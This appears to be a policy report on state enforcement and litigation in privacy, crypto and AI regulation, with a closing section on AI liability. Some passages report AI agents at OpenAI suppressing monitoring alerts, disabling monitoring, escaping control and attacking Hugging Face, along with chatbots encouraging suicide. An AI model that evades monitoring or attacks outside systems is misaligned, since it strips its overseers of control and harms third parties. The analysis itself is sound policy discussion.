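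Many states require a breach notice to describe what happened, while Massachusetts prohibits notices to its residents from describing the nature of the breach. A company can send Massachusetts residents a different letter. That costs money, which is a particular burden for a small business that has never dealt with a breach, but the company does not have to run its computers differently in each state.

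Attorneys general also developed privacy rules through investigations and negotiation. Citron (2016), in *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General*, compares their offices to laboratories of privacy enforcement. They began working on privacy in the 1990s, addressing problems such as spam and websites that had no privacy policy. Citron found that they were less constrained by politics than federal agencies and could move faster. They established basic protections for personal data, extended privacy law to intimate images and young people, and often reinforced federal standards. She also found that some of their practices reduced the impact of their work.

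California law required online services that collected Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy. Kamala Harris, then the state's attorney general, took the position that this covered mobile apps, and in 2012 six companies, including Apple and Google, agreed to give developers a place in their app stores to post their privacy policies. Developers around the world used those stores, so her reading of a state law changed what people saw in many other countries.

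Some state attorneys general declined to join the FTC's privacy cases because they wanted tougher terms than the agency usually obtained, according to *There's another sheriff in town*, a blog post about a draft of Citron's study. Dishman (2021), in *Settling Data Protection Law*, argues that settlements became de facto regulation because they required companies to make internal changes that affected their practices nationwide. She describes state attorneys general as increasingly prominent in this work.

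The credit bureau Equifax settled with 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico in 2019 over a breach that exposed data on about 147 million people. It agreed to improve its security and pay them $175 million. Indiana and Massachusetts stayed out of the settlement, so Equifax had to resolve their cases separately, and it agreed to pay both states the next year.

Congress has passed privacy laws for particular subjects, such as medical records and children's data, but never a general one, which has left large gaps. Breach laws require a company to tell people when it has lost their data, but they do not limit how much it collects. California passed a broader privacy statute in 2018, and roughly twenty states had one by 2025. People elsewhere still depend mostly on consumer protection law and on companies choosing to give everyone the same rights.

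### Why Congress acted or stayed out

Congress reversed Ain quickly because hardly anyone wanted to keep his ruling. Online services disliked it, parents had reason to fear it would lead to less moderation, and even Stratton Oakmont had stopped defending it by October 1995. Future libel victims stood to lose the most from Section 230, but they could not organize against it because they did not yet know they would be libeled. Cox and Wyden could also attach their amendment to a major telecommunications bill instead of getting a separate bill through the Senate.

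The attorneys general who pursued Backpage needed Congress because Section 230 blocked many of their cases. Almost five years passed between their first joint letter and FOSTA. Their request gained support after the Senate investigation produced evidence against Backpage, a particularly unsympathetic company. The Internet Association, then the main lobby for large online companies, removed much of the organized opposition when it endorsed a revised bill in November 2017. The Senate passed FOSTA by 97 votes to 2. With so little resistance, legislators had less reason to ask whether prosecutors needed the new crime or what would happen to the people who used these sites.

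States and companies needed Congress less urgently on privacy. States could already enforce their own laws, and companies could afford to comply with all of them. Many companies wanted a single national standard, but 47 attorneys general asked Congress in 2015 not to displace state data breach laws. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill 53 to 2, but the bill stalled after California's leaders objected that it would override stronger protections in their state.

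Congress's deadlock on privacy favored the states because their laws were already in force. A deadlock in 1995 would have left Ain's ruling in place, and New York services that moderated their boards might have faced liability as publishers until the state's highest court took up the issue four years later.

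## Cryptocurrency: a decade of enforcement before a federal statute

Congress moved even more slowly on cryptocurrency. Bitcoin appeared in 2009, but no federal statute set comprehensive rules for any kind of digital token until July 2025. Until then, the main dispute was whether a token was a security, like a company's shares, because that decided which agency and rules applied. If a token was a security, the seller had to register it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed disclosures. Otherwise, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) could pursue fraud but had no general power to license the exchanges where people bought the token.

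### New York's license

In June 2015, before Congress had passed a cryptocurrency law, New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which regulates banks and insurers, finalized a regulation requiring most companies that store, exchange or issue virtual currency for New Yorkers to get a license. The license soon became known as the BitLicense. Because the state set these requirements in a published rule rather than through a lawsuit, companies could read their duties in advance.

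The duties were heavy for a start-up. A licensee had to hold the same type and amount of currency as it owed its customers, and could not lend or spend it. It needed enough capital to satisfy NYDFS, a bond or trust account to protect customers, a compliance officer, and a cybersecurity program with yearly tests. It also had to get approval before launching a materially new product. The agency exempted people who only developed software.

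Existing companies had 45 days to apply, according to Katten's *New York BitLicense Regulations Virtually Certain to Significantly Impact Transactions*. The application fee was $5,000, but Crowell & Moring's *New Law Gives NYDFS Authority to Make Virtual Currency Business Activities* notes that applicants typically spend far more preparing their paperwork. Bitstamp, an exchange that applied in 2015, put its cost at about $100,000.

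Many companies left New York instead. The public radio network WAMC (2015) named eleven, including the exchanges Bitfinex, Kraken and Poloniex. Kraken said the protection of New York law came "at a price that exceeds the market opportunity of servicing New York residents", according to Finance Magnates' *Bitfinex, Kraken Latest to Pull out of NY*. But Fortune (2015) cautioned against overstating the departures, because most of the best-funded companies, such as Coinbase and Circle, were staying.

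Companies that stayed faced a long wait for a license. The licensing process stalled after the agency's chief left, according to Reuters' *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016), and Wieczner (2018) counted only four licensed companies after nearly three years. There were 22 by May 2022, according to Deloitte's *NYDFS releases guidance for U.S. dollar-backed stablecoins*. New York let in more companies than these figures show, because some, such as Gemini, obtained a trust company charter instead. Large firms were still receiving new licenses in 2025 and 2026, and Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) argues that the legitimacy of a license now helps a company win business worldwide.

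The best evidence that New York's license protected people comes from FTX, an exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after its founder had taken billions of dollars of customers' money. Its American arm had no New York license and did not serve New Yorkers. That doesn't show New York's examiners would have caught the fraud, since the license requirement also kept out honest exchanges.

Other failures still affected New Yorkers. New York's attorney general alleged that Celsius, a crypto lender that failed the same year, had more than 26,000 customers in the state without a license. Gemini, which New York supervised, ran a program that lent customers' coins to an affiliate of a licensed trading firm. The affiliate froze withdrawals in November 2022, and at least 29,000 New Yorkers could not get their coins back until 2024.

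The license's drawbacks are just as hard to measure. New Yorkers had fewer exchanges to choose from and may have paid higher fees, but nobody appears to have compared those drawbacks with the losses they avoided. Wieczner reported that ShapeShift's founder called the license "an absolute failure", though he had pulled his exchange out of New York rather than apply.

### Tether's reserves

A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Its holders depend on the issuer having enough money to buy it back. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, has the same owners and managers as the exchange Bitfinex. In 2018 Bitfinex lost access to about $850 million held by a payment processor, and Tether lent it money from the reserves backing the stablecoin.

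New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated both companies under the Martin Act, a 1921 state law against financial fraud. They settled in February 2021 for $18.5 million. According to ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*, the investigation found that Tether had falsely claimed that it always held a dollar for every coin. The companies also agreed to stop dealing with New Yorkers and to report on their reserves for two years.

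Tether admitted no wrongdoing and pointed out that the state had not found that it ever issued coins without backing. That reading is generous to Tether, because the settlement records that in November 2018 the coins "were again no longer backed one-to-one" by dollars in a Tether bank account, according to Blockworks' *Tether's Settlement With the NYAG a 'Positive' For Industry*. Eight months after the settlement, the CFTC fined Tether $41 million because it found that Tether had held enough dollars to back its coins on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018.

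The reporting terms had more effect than the fine, which was tiny compared with the $34 billion of coins then in circulation. In May 2021 Tether published its first breakdown of its reserves, which showed that about half were in commercial paper, or short-term corporate debt. Critics asked whose debt it was and whether Tether could sell it in a panic. By October 2022 Tether said it no longer held any commercial paper.

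Congress adopted stricter versions of these terms in the *GENIUS Act*, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. The table compares the law firm Hunton's summary of the settlement with the Act's reserve rules.

| Subject | Tether settlement, 2021 | GENIUS Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Any type, but Tether must disclose loans to affiliates | At least one dollar per dollar of coins, in cash, short-term Treasury debt and similar assets |
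| Public reports | Quarterly, with the percentage in each category | Monthly, with the amount and composition, average maturity and place of custody |
| Verification | Supporting documents go to the attorney general | An accounting firm examines each report, and the chief executive and finance chief certify it |
| Use of reserves | Tether keeps them apart from operating accounts | Issuers may not pledge or reuse them, with narrow exceptions |
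| Duration | Two years | No end date |

The statute clearly resembles the settlement, but the evidence does not show that Congress copied it. King & Spalding's *New York Charts Its Course* (2026) reports that Congress modeled several parts of the statute on guidance that NYDFS issued in June 2022. That guidance required full reserves, clear redemption policies and a monthly check by an independent accountant, as Hunton explains. The law firm's account does not mention Tether. The settlement might have influenced the guidance, but NYDFS had approved its first stablecoins in 2018, well before James settled. Tether also says it proposed the public disclosures itself. Both offices could have arrived at similar terms simply because anyone who holds a stablecoin wants to know what backs it.

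New York's licensing agency arguably shaped the federal statute, which also leaves states a role. A company other than an insured bank may choose state supervision and operate nationwide if it has less than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding and federal officials find the state's rules "substantially similar" to their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026). In June 2026 New York became the first state to propose rules meant to meet that standard. Under its draft, an issuer whose reserves fall short must immediately stop creating stablecoins, and must generally start redeeming them if the shortfall lasts 15 business days.

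The federal act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. A company based in El Salvador issues Tether's main coin, so the coin falls under separate provisions for foreign issuers.

### Ripple and Terraform

The SEC relied on a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange groves. A Florida company, Howey, sold strips of its groves to investors, most of whom also paid it to tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Court held that this was an "investment contract", one of the types of security listed in federal law, because people had put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from someone else's efforts.

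In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple, a San Francisco company, for selling more than $1.3 billion of a token called XRP without registering it. The SEC did not allege fraud. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, announced within a week that it would suspend trading in XRP, and other exchanges did the same. The complaint did not bind these exchanges, but the SEC could have sued them next. The price of XRP fell by more than half.

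On 13 July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that Ripple had broken the law when it sold about $729 million of XRP directly to institutions, because these buyers knew they were funding Ripple's work. But she found no violation in its sales on exchanges. Buyers there could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or another seller, so she thought they could not reasonably have expected Ripple to use it to make them a profit.

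Eighteen days later, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court rejected that distinction. His case concerned Terraform Labs, whose stablecoin TerraUSD had no conventional reserves and was supposed to keep its price through trades with a sister token, Luna. Both collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion. Rakoff reasoned that how someone bought a token does not matter under the Howey test, and that Terraform had promoted its tokens to exchange customers and institutions alike.

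Torres had evidence about actual sales, while Rakoff, whose case was at an earlier stage, had only allegations. Rakoff's reading still seems more natural. People who buy shares on a stock exchange don't know the seller either, and Torres's approach protects ordinary buyers less than institutions, which can better look after themselves. But because the two opinions conflicted, an exchange could not be sure which tokens it could safely list.

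### Coinbase asks for rules

Coinbase petitioned the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for digital tokens. It argued that the existing rules did not fit tokens because they assume that a security has a company behind it that can file financial reports. The SEC had not answered the petition when it sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. It denied the petition that December.

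On 13 January 2025 the Third Circuit appeals court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal to write new rules. The judges ordered a better explanation but declined to order the rules Coinbase wanted. In a separate opinion, Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote that the SEC's old regulations fit the technology poorly and that suing companies without clarifying those regulations raised constitutional concerns about fair notice, the principle Wyndham had invoked against the FTC.

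Katherine Polk Failla, the judge hearing the SEC's own suit against Coinbase, was less sympathetic to the company. In March 2024 she let most of the suit proceed, finding that the Howey test and the decisions applying it had given Coinbase enough warning. In January 2025 she allowed Coinbase to take the central legal question to an appeals court before the case ended.

### The reversal, and Oregon's suit

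That appeal never reached a decision. Trump returned to office the same month, and on 27 February 2025 the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, permanently giving up those claims. Coinbase paid no penalty. The SEC later dropped its suits against the exchanges Kraken and Binance.

Ripple's case was harder to undo. Torres had fined the company $125 million in 2024 and ordered it not to repeat the violation. In 2025, the SEC and Ripple agreed to cut the fine to $50 million and lift the order, but Torres refused twice, holding that the parties could not set aside a court's final judgment by agreement. The SEC and Ripple dropped their appeals that August, and the full fine stood. The FTC's commissioners, by contrast, did not need a judge's permission to cancel the Rytr order. Because the Ripple and Coinbase appeals ended, no appeals court resolved the disagreement between Torres and Rakoff.

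Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued Coinbase on 18 April 2025, seven weeks after the SEC had dropped its suit. He alleged that the company had sold unregistered securities to Oregonians, naming 31 tokens, and said states had to fill the gap left by federal regulators. He could sue because Oregon has its own securities law, with a test much like the federal Howey test, and the SEC's dismissal did not bind the state.

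Coinbase called Oregon's suit a copy of the one it had just defeated. The description fits the legal theory, but the SEC had dropped its case, not lost it. If Oregon won, Coinbase would be unable to sell the tokens there without registration, even though federal officials no longer treated them as securities.

Oregon's response was unusual at the time. Ten states had brought proceedings in 2023 over a Coinbase program that paid customers for locking up their tokens, and Vermont, South Carolina and Kentucky dropped theirs within weeks of the SEC's retreat. But states have generally become more independent of federal enforcement. DLA Piper's *The State AG Dispatch* (2026) describes attorneys general hiring former federal officials and pursuing matters that federal agencies leave alone, and predicts that states will diverge on how they supervise stablecoin reserves.

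### The market-structure bill

The GENIUS Act covers payment stablecoins and leaves the status of most other tokens open. A second bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would divide authority over those tokens between the SEC and the CFTC, with most going to the CFTC. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that critics saw this as a way for the industry to get a weaker regulator, because the CFTC is far smaller. Industry executives denied this. The version that the House passed in July 2025 would also have prevented states from requiring registration of many tokens, which would have undercut future suits like Oregon's.

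On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the CLARITY Act, short of the 60 votes needed. Senators therefore never voted separately on its rules against market manipulation, as EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) notes. Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, was still arguing in November that the bill closed a loophole Democrats had objected to. Daodu's *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (2026) explains that the bill, like the pending AI bills, will expire unless it passes by 3 January 2027.

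The stablecoin law had passed the Senate 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. It covered a narrower subject and had a working model in New York, while no comparable model existed for dividing oversight of thousands of tokens between two federal agencies. The industry also had less need to compromise once the SEC had stopped suing it. That need may return, because a future SEC could read the securities laws as the previous one did and sue again.

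### Unfair notice or necessary policing

The crypto industry complains that the SEC punished companies for breaking rules it would not write. The history gives this some support. New York licensed a Ripple subsidiary to deal in XRP in 2016, four years before the SEC called Ripple's XRP sales illegal. The SEC allowed Coinbase to sell its own shares to the public in April 2021, then sued it two years later over much the same business. The agency replied that clearing a company's share documents does not mean approving its business, which is legally correct but would have been little help to a lawyer advising Coinbase.

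The companies did have some warning. In 2017, the SEC published a report concluding that one group's tokens were securities and that the same law could apply to others. According to the SEC's complaint against Ripple, the company's lawyers told it in 2012 that there was some risk XRP was a security. Torres rejected Ripple's fair-notice defense for its sales to institutions, but Bibas was more receptive to the argument in his separate opinion.

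Defenders of the SEC's approach can point to real frauds. In December 2017 the agency obtained an emergency freeze on the assets of PlexCoin, whose promoters had raised up to $15 million by promising investors a profit of 1,354% in under a month. In April 2024 a jury found Terraform and its founder, Do Kwon, liable for fraud. They had claimed that a popular Korean payment app ran on Terraform's technology, and had hidden that a trading firm helped prop up TerraUSD in 2021. Kwon later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

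Unlike the PlexCoin case, the Terraform case mostly failed to prevent further losses. The SEC served Kwon with a subpoena about another of his products eight months before TerraUSD collapsed. He fought it in court, and the agency didn't sue him over TerraUSD until February 2023, after the money was gone. Terraform agreed to pay about $4.5 billion, but it was bankrupt, and the SEC expected to collect little.

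These frauds do little to justify the suits against Ripple and Coinbase, in which the SEC alleged no fraud. The SEC could have kept pursuing people like Kwon while writing registration rules for exchanges. Defenders can answer that rules take years and that even an honest exchange is dangerous if it holds customers' money without supervision, because customers, like those of FTX, can't know whether it is honest. But that is an argument for supervising exchanges, and by early 2025 the lawsuits had not brought Coinbase under the SEC's supervision. Rules would also have been harder to discard. The SEC ended the Coinbase case with a short court filing, but to repeal a regulation, it would have had to ask for public comment and give reasons that a judge could review.

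## What the cases share, and whether they help oversight of frontier systems

The cases differ in who brought them, how much legal force they have, and whether they concern a finished product or the way a company develops its models. The table shows each case's status in early December 2026.

| Case | Enforcer | Law used | Legal force so far | Change in company conduct | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
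| Everalbum, Rite Aid, Rytr | FTC | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Consent orders; the FTC later cancelled Rytr's | Deleted models, a ban on facial recognition | Products, and models built with misused data |
| Chatbot deaths | Families | Product liability, negligence | Rulings on early motions, settlements | Parental controls and limits for minors, partly because of the suits | Product |
| Books used in training | Authors | Copyright | Conflicting trial-court rulings, a $1.5 billion settlement | Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated files | Development, but only the data |
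| OpenAI's restructuring | Delaware and California | Charity law | Binding agreements | The nonprofit kept control, and its safety committee can halt a release | Development and release |
| Uber crash | Arizona county prosecutors | Homicide law | The driver's guilty plea; no charge against Uber | Two employees in each test car, years before the plea | Road testing |
| Fake nude images | San Francisco's city attorney | Unfair Competition Law | A settlement with one operator | Ten sites closed or left California | Product |
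| Florida State shooting | Florida | Criminal complicity | A subpoena; no charges | None clearly due to the investigation | Product |
| ChatGPT's safety | Florida and eight other states | Mainly consumer protection | Complaints | A version for teenagers, launched before eight of the nine suits | Mostly product |
| Hugging Face attack | California | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | Complaint | OpenAI says it is isolating its tests better | Development |

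Companies agreed to nearly all the binding terms in the table. No judge appears to have ordered a developer, after a contested trial, to change how it trains or tests a frontier model. California's suit, one of the newest, addresses training and testing most directly.

### Policy made by settlement

Scholars were debating this way of making policy long before the first chatbot lawsuits. *Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi, 2002) collects case studies of suits over tobacco, guns, lead paint, breast implants and health insurance. Its main objection is that lawsuits pressure companies financially to accept negotiated rules, with less public input and accountability than ordinary regulation. The 1998 tobacco settlement also worked much like a tax, because cigarette makers raised their prices to cover the payments.

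A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, explains why officials find the method attractive. By suing the major firms in an industry, they can cover almost as much of it as a regulation would, without the procedures that an agency must follow. The resulting terms are also hard for outsiders to challenge. OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California were likewise made without public procedure, but they cover much less of the industry because they bind only one frontier developer.

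Other scholars see these suits as an established part of American government. In *Federalism on Trial* (2015), the political scientist Paul Nolette traced how attorneys general used coordinated suits to make national policy, notably on the marketing and pricing of drugs. He found that they often added to federal regulation instead of resisting it. The law professor Margaret Lemos was more critical in a 2012 article, *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public*. She argued that an attorney general who seeks money for residents acts much like the lawyer in a class action, but that the residents lack protections class members have, such as notice and a chance to opt out. A weak state settlement could therefore hurt the people it is meant to help if it limits what they can recover themselves.

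Voters elect most attorneys general, which partly answers Viscusi's objection. But an order from Bonta about how OpenAI tests its models would also affect people in Ohio, who can't vote against him. The objection is strongest when a settlement replaces a rule that a legislature has already chosen. Congress has not chosen one for frontier models, so a company that refuses to negotiate currently has no comprehensive federal rule to follow instead.

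### Whether lawsuits punish disclosure

Bonta took some of his evidence from OpenAI's own publications. According to Boone, the company reported in early October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI also says it published a technical report after the Hugging Face attack, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organizations affected (Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a company that investigates less gives plaintiffs less evidence to use against it.

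*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ketan Ramakrishnan, treats the incentive not to investigate dangers as one of the most serious defects of relying on lawsuits. A company that studies a danger can cite its diligence in court, but it also creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test and report. AI developers face much weaker requirements, and outsiders depend on them for most information about the risks.

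The incentive can also affect how a company releases a model. If hackers misuse a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer's records may show what happened. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, victims may never prove which model the hackers used. Ramakrishnan points out that publishing a model for download, the riskier kind of release, can therefore carry less legal risk for the developer.

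Cybersecurity offers some evidence that this happens in practice. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers often bring in lawyers soon after a hack so that the findings stay out of later lawsuits. Those lawyers sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place. Insurers therefore still lack good evidence about which safeguards work, after more than two decades of selling cyber insurance.

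Gabriel Weil, a law professor and perhaps the leading advocate of using liability to control AI risk, accepts part of the criticism. In an exchange about *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he agreed that companies might work hard to eliminate small, visible accidents while doing little about the catastrophic risk behind them. Everyone else would then lose the warning those accidents provide.

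But lawsuits and subpoenas also bring out facts that companies have not disclosed. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control when it told Bonta's office that there had been more than 80. Ramakrishnan cites a study in which private lawyers' investigations helped start some car recalls. Good records can also help a defendant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' legal exposure. Defending itself against the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed mental health testing and pointed to a scorecard it had published.

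The lawsuits have not stopped OpenAI from publishing research so far. Its study showing that more capable models are harder to supervise appeared a few weeks after eight states had sued. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI is only one company and is under unusual scrutiny. Outsiders also cannot know how many tests a laboratory decided not to run.

Bonta's case could encourage other developers to disclose more if a court penalizes OpenAI for hiding incidents that contradict its public assurances, or to publish less if OpenAI's candid research becomes the main evidence against it. A state could reduce the second effect by giving companies credit in settlements for prompt reporting. Aviation has a similar arrangement. Since the 1970s pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within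 ten days.

One of Ramakrishnan's proposals would instead penalize silence by making a developer that loses an injury suit pay extra if it had failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. He doubts that even this would fully offset the temptation not to look.

### Whether a court can judge a safety test

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warned in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that judges without technical training could shape AI development in ways they don't intend. He considered it premature to rely on injury law while people still disagree about what counts as responsible AI development. Some of the October suits illustrate his concern because they would leave a judge to decide whether self-improving models are aligned with human values.

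Much of what a judge would have to decide is more ordinary. California alleges that staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and a court can examine who received each alert and what they did next. Ramakrishnan compares this to a case about a careless driver, which a jury can decide without understanding the driver's brain. In lawsuits over cars, judges already look at accident rates, company policies and decisions to release a design despite known risks.

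Weil thinks judges will ask too little of developers. He expects them to check whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built a system with those capabilities at all (Weil (2025), *The Case for AI Liability*). He notes that in a suit over a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies have instead argued that their precautions were reasonable, which juries are used to deciding.

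Finding independent experts may be harder than explaining the issues to a judge. Former employees of the frontier companies founded many of the organizations that test models for dangerous capabilities, and some of these founders may still hold shares in the companies. The organizations also depend on the companies for access to the models they test. Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to let an injured person's case reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging suicide.

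A court could also appoint experts to supervise compliance with an order. The 2002 judgment that settled the federal antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code. The experts gave the court knowledge it lacked. But Microsoft was slow to produce adequate technical documents, so parts of the judgment lasted until 2011, several years longer than planned. If the testing of AI agents were delayed that long, developers would release many generations of models in the meantime.

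Courts are therefore better placed to decide what OpenAI did in July than to prescribe how every laboratory should test its next model. A court order could still require precautions that are likely to stay useful, such as keeping records and having people watch dangerous tests.

### Harm too large to pay for

Most injury law assumes that the victim can sue afterwards and the defendant can pay. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (California Department of Justice). If that happened, a damages award would come too late to undo the harm.

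Weil replies that the threat of having to pay damages works before any harm occurs. He argues that people disagree so deeply about AI risk that legislators may adopt rules that are far too strict or far too weak, while liability requires no prior agreement about the danger. A company that expects accidents will spend more to avoid them, and one that doesn't will lose little if it is right. He would go beyond negligence to strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite, which courts already subject to strict liability.

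The argument weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and it can choose among three levels of safety spending. The last two columns below follow from his figures, assuming that a catastrophe would cost the company everything it owns.

| Safety program | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Company's expected loss |
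|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is best when everyone's losses are counted, with a combined cost of $400 million against more than $2 billion for the basic one. But under strict liability, the company counts only what it could lose itself. Its total cost is then $60 million for the basic program, $75 million for the advanced one and $205 million for the comprehensive one, so it chooses the basic program, which is the least safe.

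Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule because a careful company might escape liability altogether. On these numbers, the advanced program would then be worthwhile for a company that was sure a jury would find it careful enough. The company would pay $50 million for safety, instead of $60 million in safety spending and expected losses under the basic program. But the comprehensive program still wouldn't be worthwhile for the company, because it would cost $200 million even if it removed all risk of liability.

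Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruin after causing enormous harm might rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose.

Weil's main proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is to make companies pay for catastrophic risk while they can still afford it. Suppose a testing program has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the program also typically causes ten small accidents that lead to lawsuits, a court could add $100 million in punitive damages to each award. The company would then pay for the risk it had created even if the catastrophe never happened.

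The Constitution makes this difficult. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss would rarely be constitutional. If a small accident caused $1 million in damage, a court following that guidance could award about $9 million in punitive damages, far short of $100 million. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises a similar constitutional objection and adds that judges would struggle to tell which small accidents indicate a larger danger. It proposes that the government insure catastrophic risk, charge developers according to the risk they create, and return the money to industry for research into reducing that risk.

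Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous (Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026)). But by April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). If no insurer sold the required coverage, the requirement would amount to a ban. That might suit someone who thinks the models are too dangerous to build, but a ban is different from making developers pay for their risks.

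Unlike injured people, state attorneys general can ask a judge to stop dangerous conduct before anyone dies. But they still need evidence of the danger, and in practice they have had to wait for an accident to get it. The federal government has set up reviews of new frontier models, but companies can decline to take part (Roll Call).

Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about the timing of regulation. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on injury law instead. That year he also debated Weil, who had argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) against treating lawsuits as a stopgap. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought dangerous capabilities were emerging and that independent experts or officials needed legal power to check developers' work before harm occurred. He would keep liability, but no longer as the main safeguard.

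### Suing one company at a time

OpenAI has some reason to feel singled out, because no state appears to have sued Anthropic, Google or Meta over the similar attacks their models carried out.

States had a good reason to start with OpenAI in the consumer cases. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the complaints described in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), so an attorney general with few lawyers can reach more users by suing OpenAI than by suing a small competitor. Market share is a weaker reason for a suit over testing, because an experimental model can attack a hospital or a government database even if few people use the company's chatbot. The severity of the July attack better justifies California's choice.

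The order in which states sue developers also affects disclosure. If states sue OpenAI first because it has published the most, its competitors will learn to publish less. States could avoid this by sending every frontier developer the same questions about losses of control and comparing the answers before deciding whom to sue. The FTC's investigation of several AI companies comes closer to that approach.

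A settlement could also affect competitors indirectly, as the Meta agreement is meant to do. But a company may hesitate to copy a competitor's security measures if the terms are vague or the auditor's reports are secret. For a dangerous kind of test, the risk remains if even one laboratory declines to adopt the measures.

### Conflicting demands and their cost

When state requirements differ, a company can often satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest. If one state requires alerts to parents and another requires late-night limits for teenagers, OpenAI can provide both everywhere. For training and testing, the strictest state would in effect set the standard everywhere.

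Weil expects injury law to vary less than statutes do, because courts in every state ask similar questions about duty, carelessness, causation and damage. Strict liability would reduce the differences further, since it does not specify which precautions a company must take. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* also favors general laws, but because they compensate people for harm without making a business liable merely for using AI. Neither argument fully covers injunctions, which could require different conduct in different states even under similar laws.

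Some demands do conflict. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted, as possible evidence in copyright suits. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users and could conflict with privacy laws. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A similar conflict could arise if one state required chatbot companies to report dangerous conversations to the police while another restricted sharing mental health information.

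Researchers on AI and federalism largely agree that the patchwork has costs but disagree about the remedy. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) surveys this work, including an article by Cooper and Razis, who value states as laboratories but consider separate state regimes far from ideal for a technology that crosses state lines. It also lists Kristin O'Donoghue's *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation is Bad. A Moratorium is Worse*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a middle course in which states align their standards to reduce the burden on developers but still protect their residents.

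Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what the state patchwork costs a frontier developer. Schmidt (2026), in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, describes California's requirements as a significant burden but gives no amount. The best-known numbers are forecasts about privacy law. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that separate state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. In 2019, economists working for California's Justice Department estimated that businesses might spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance with the state's privacy law.

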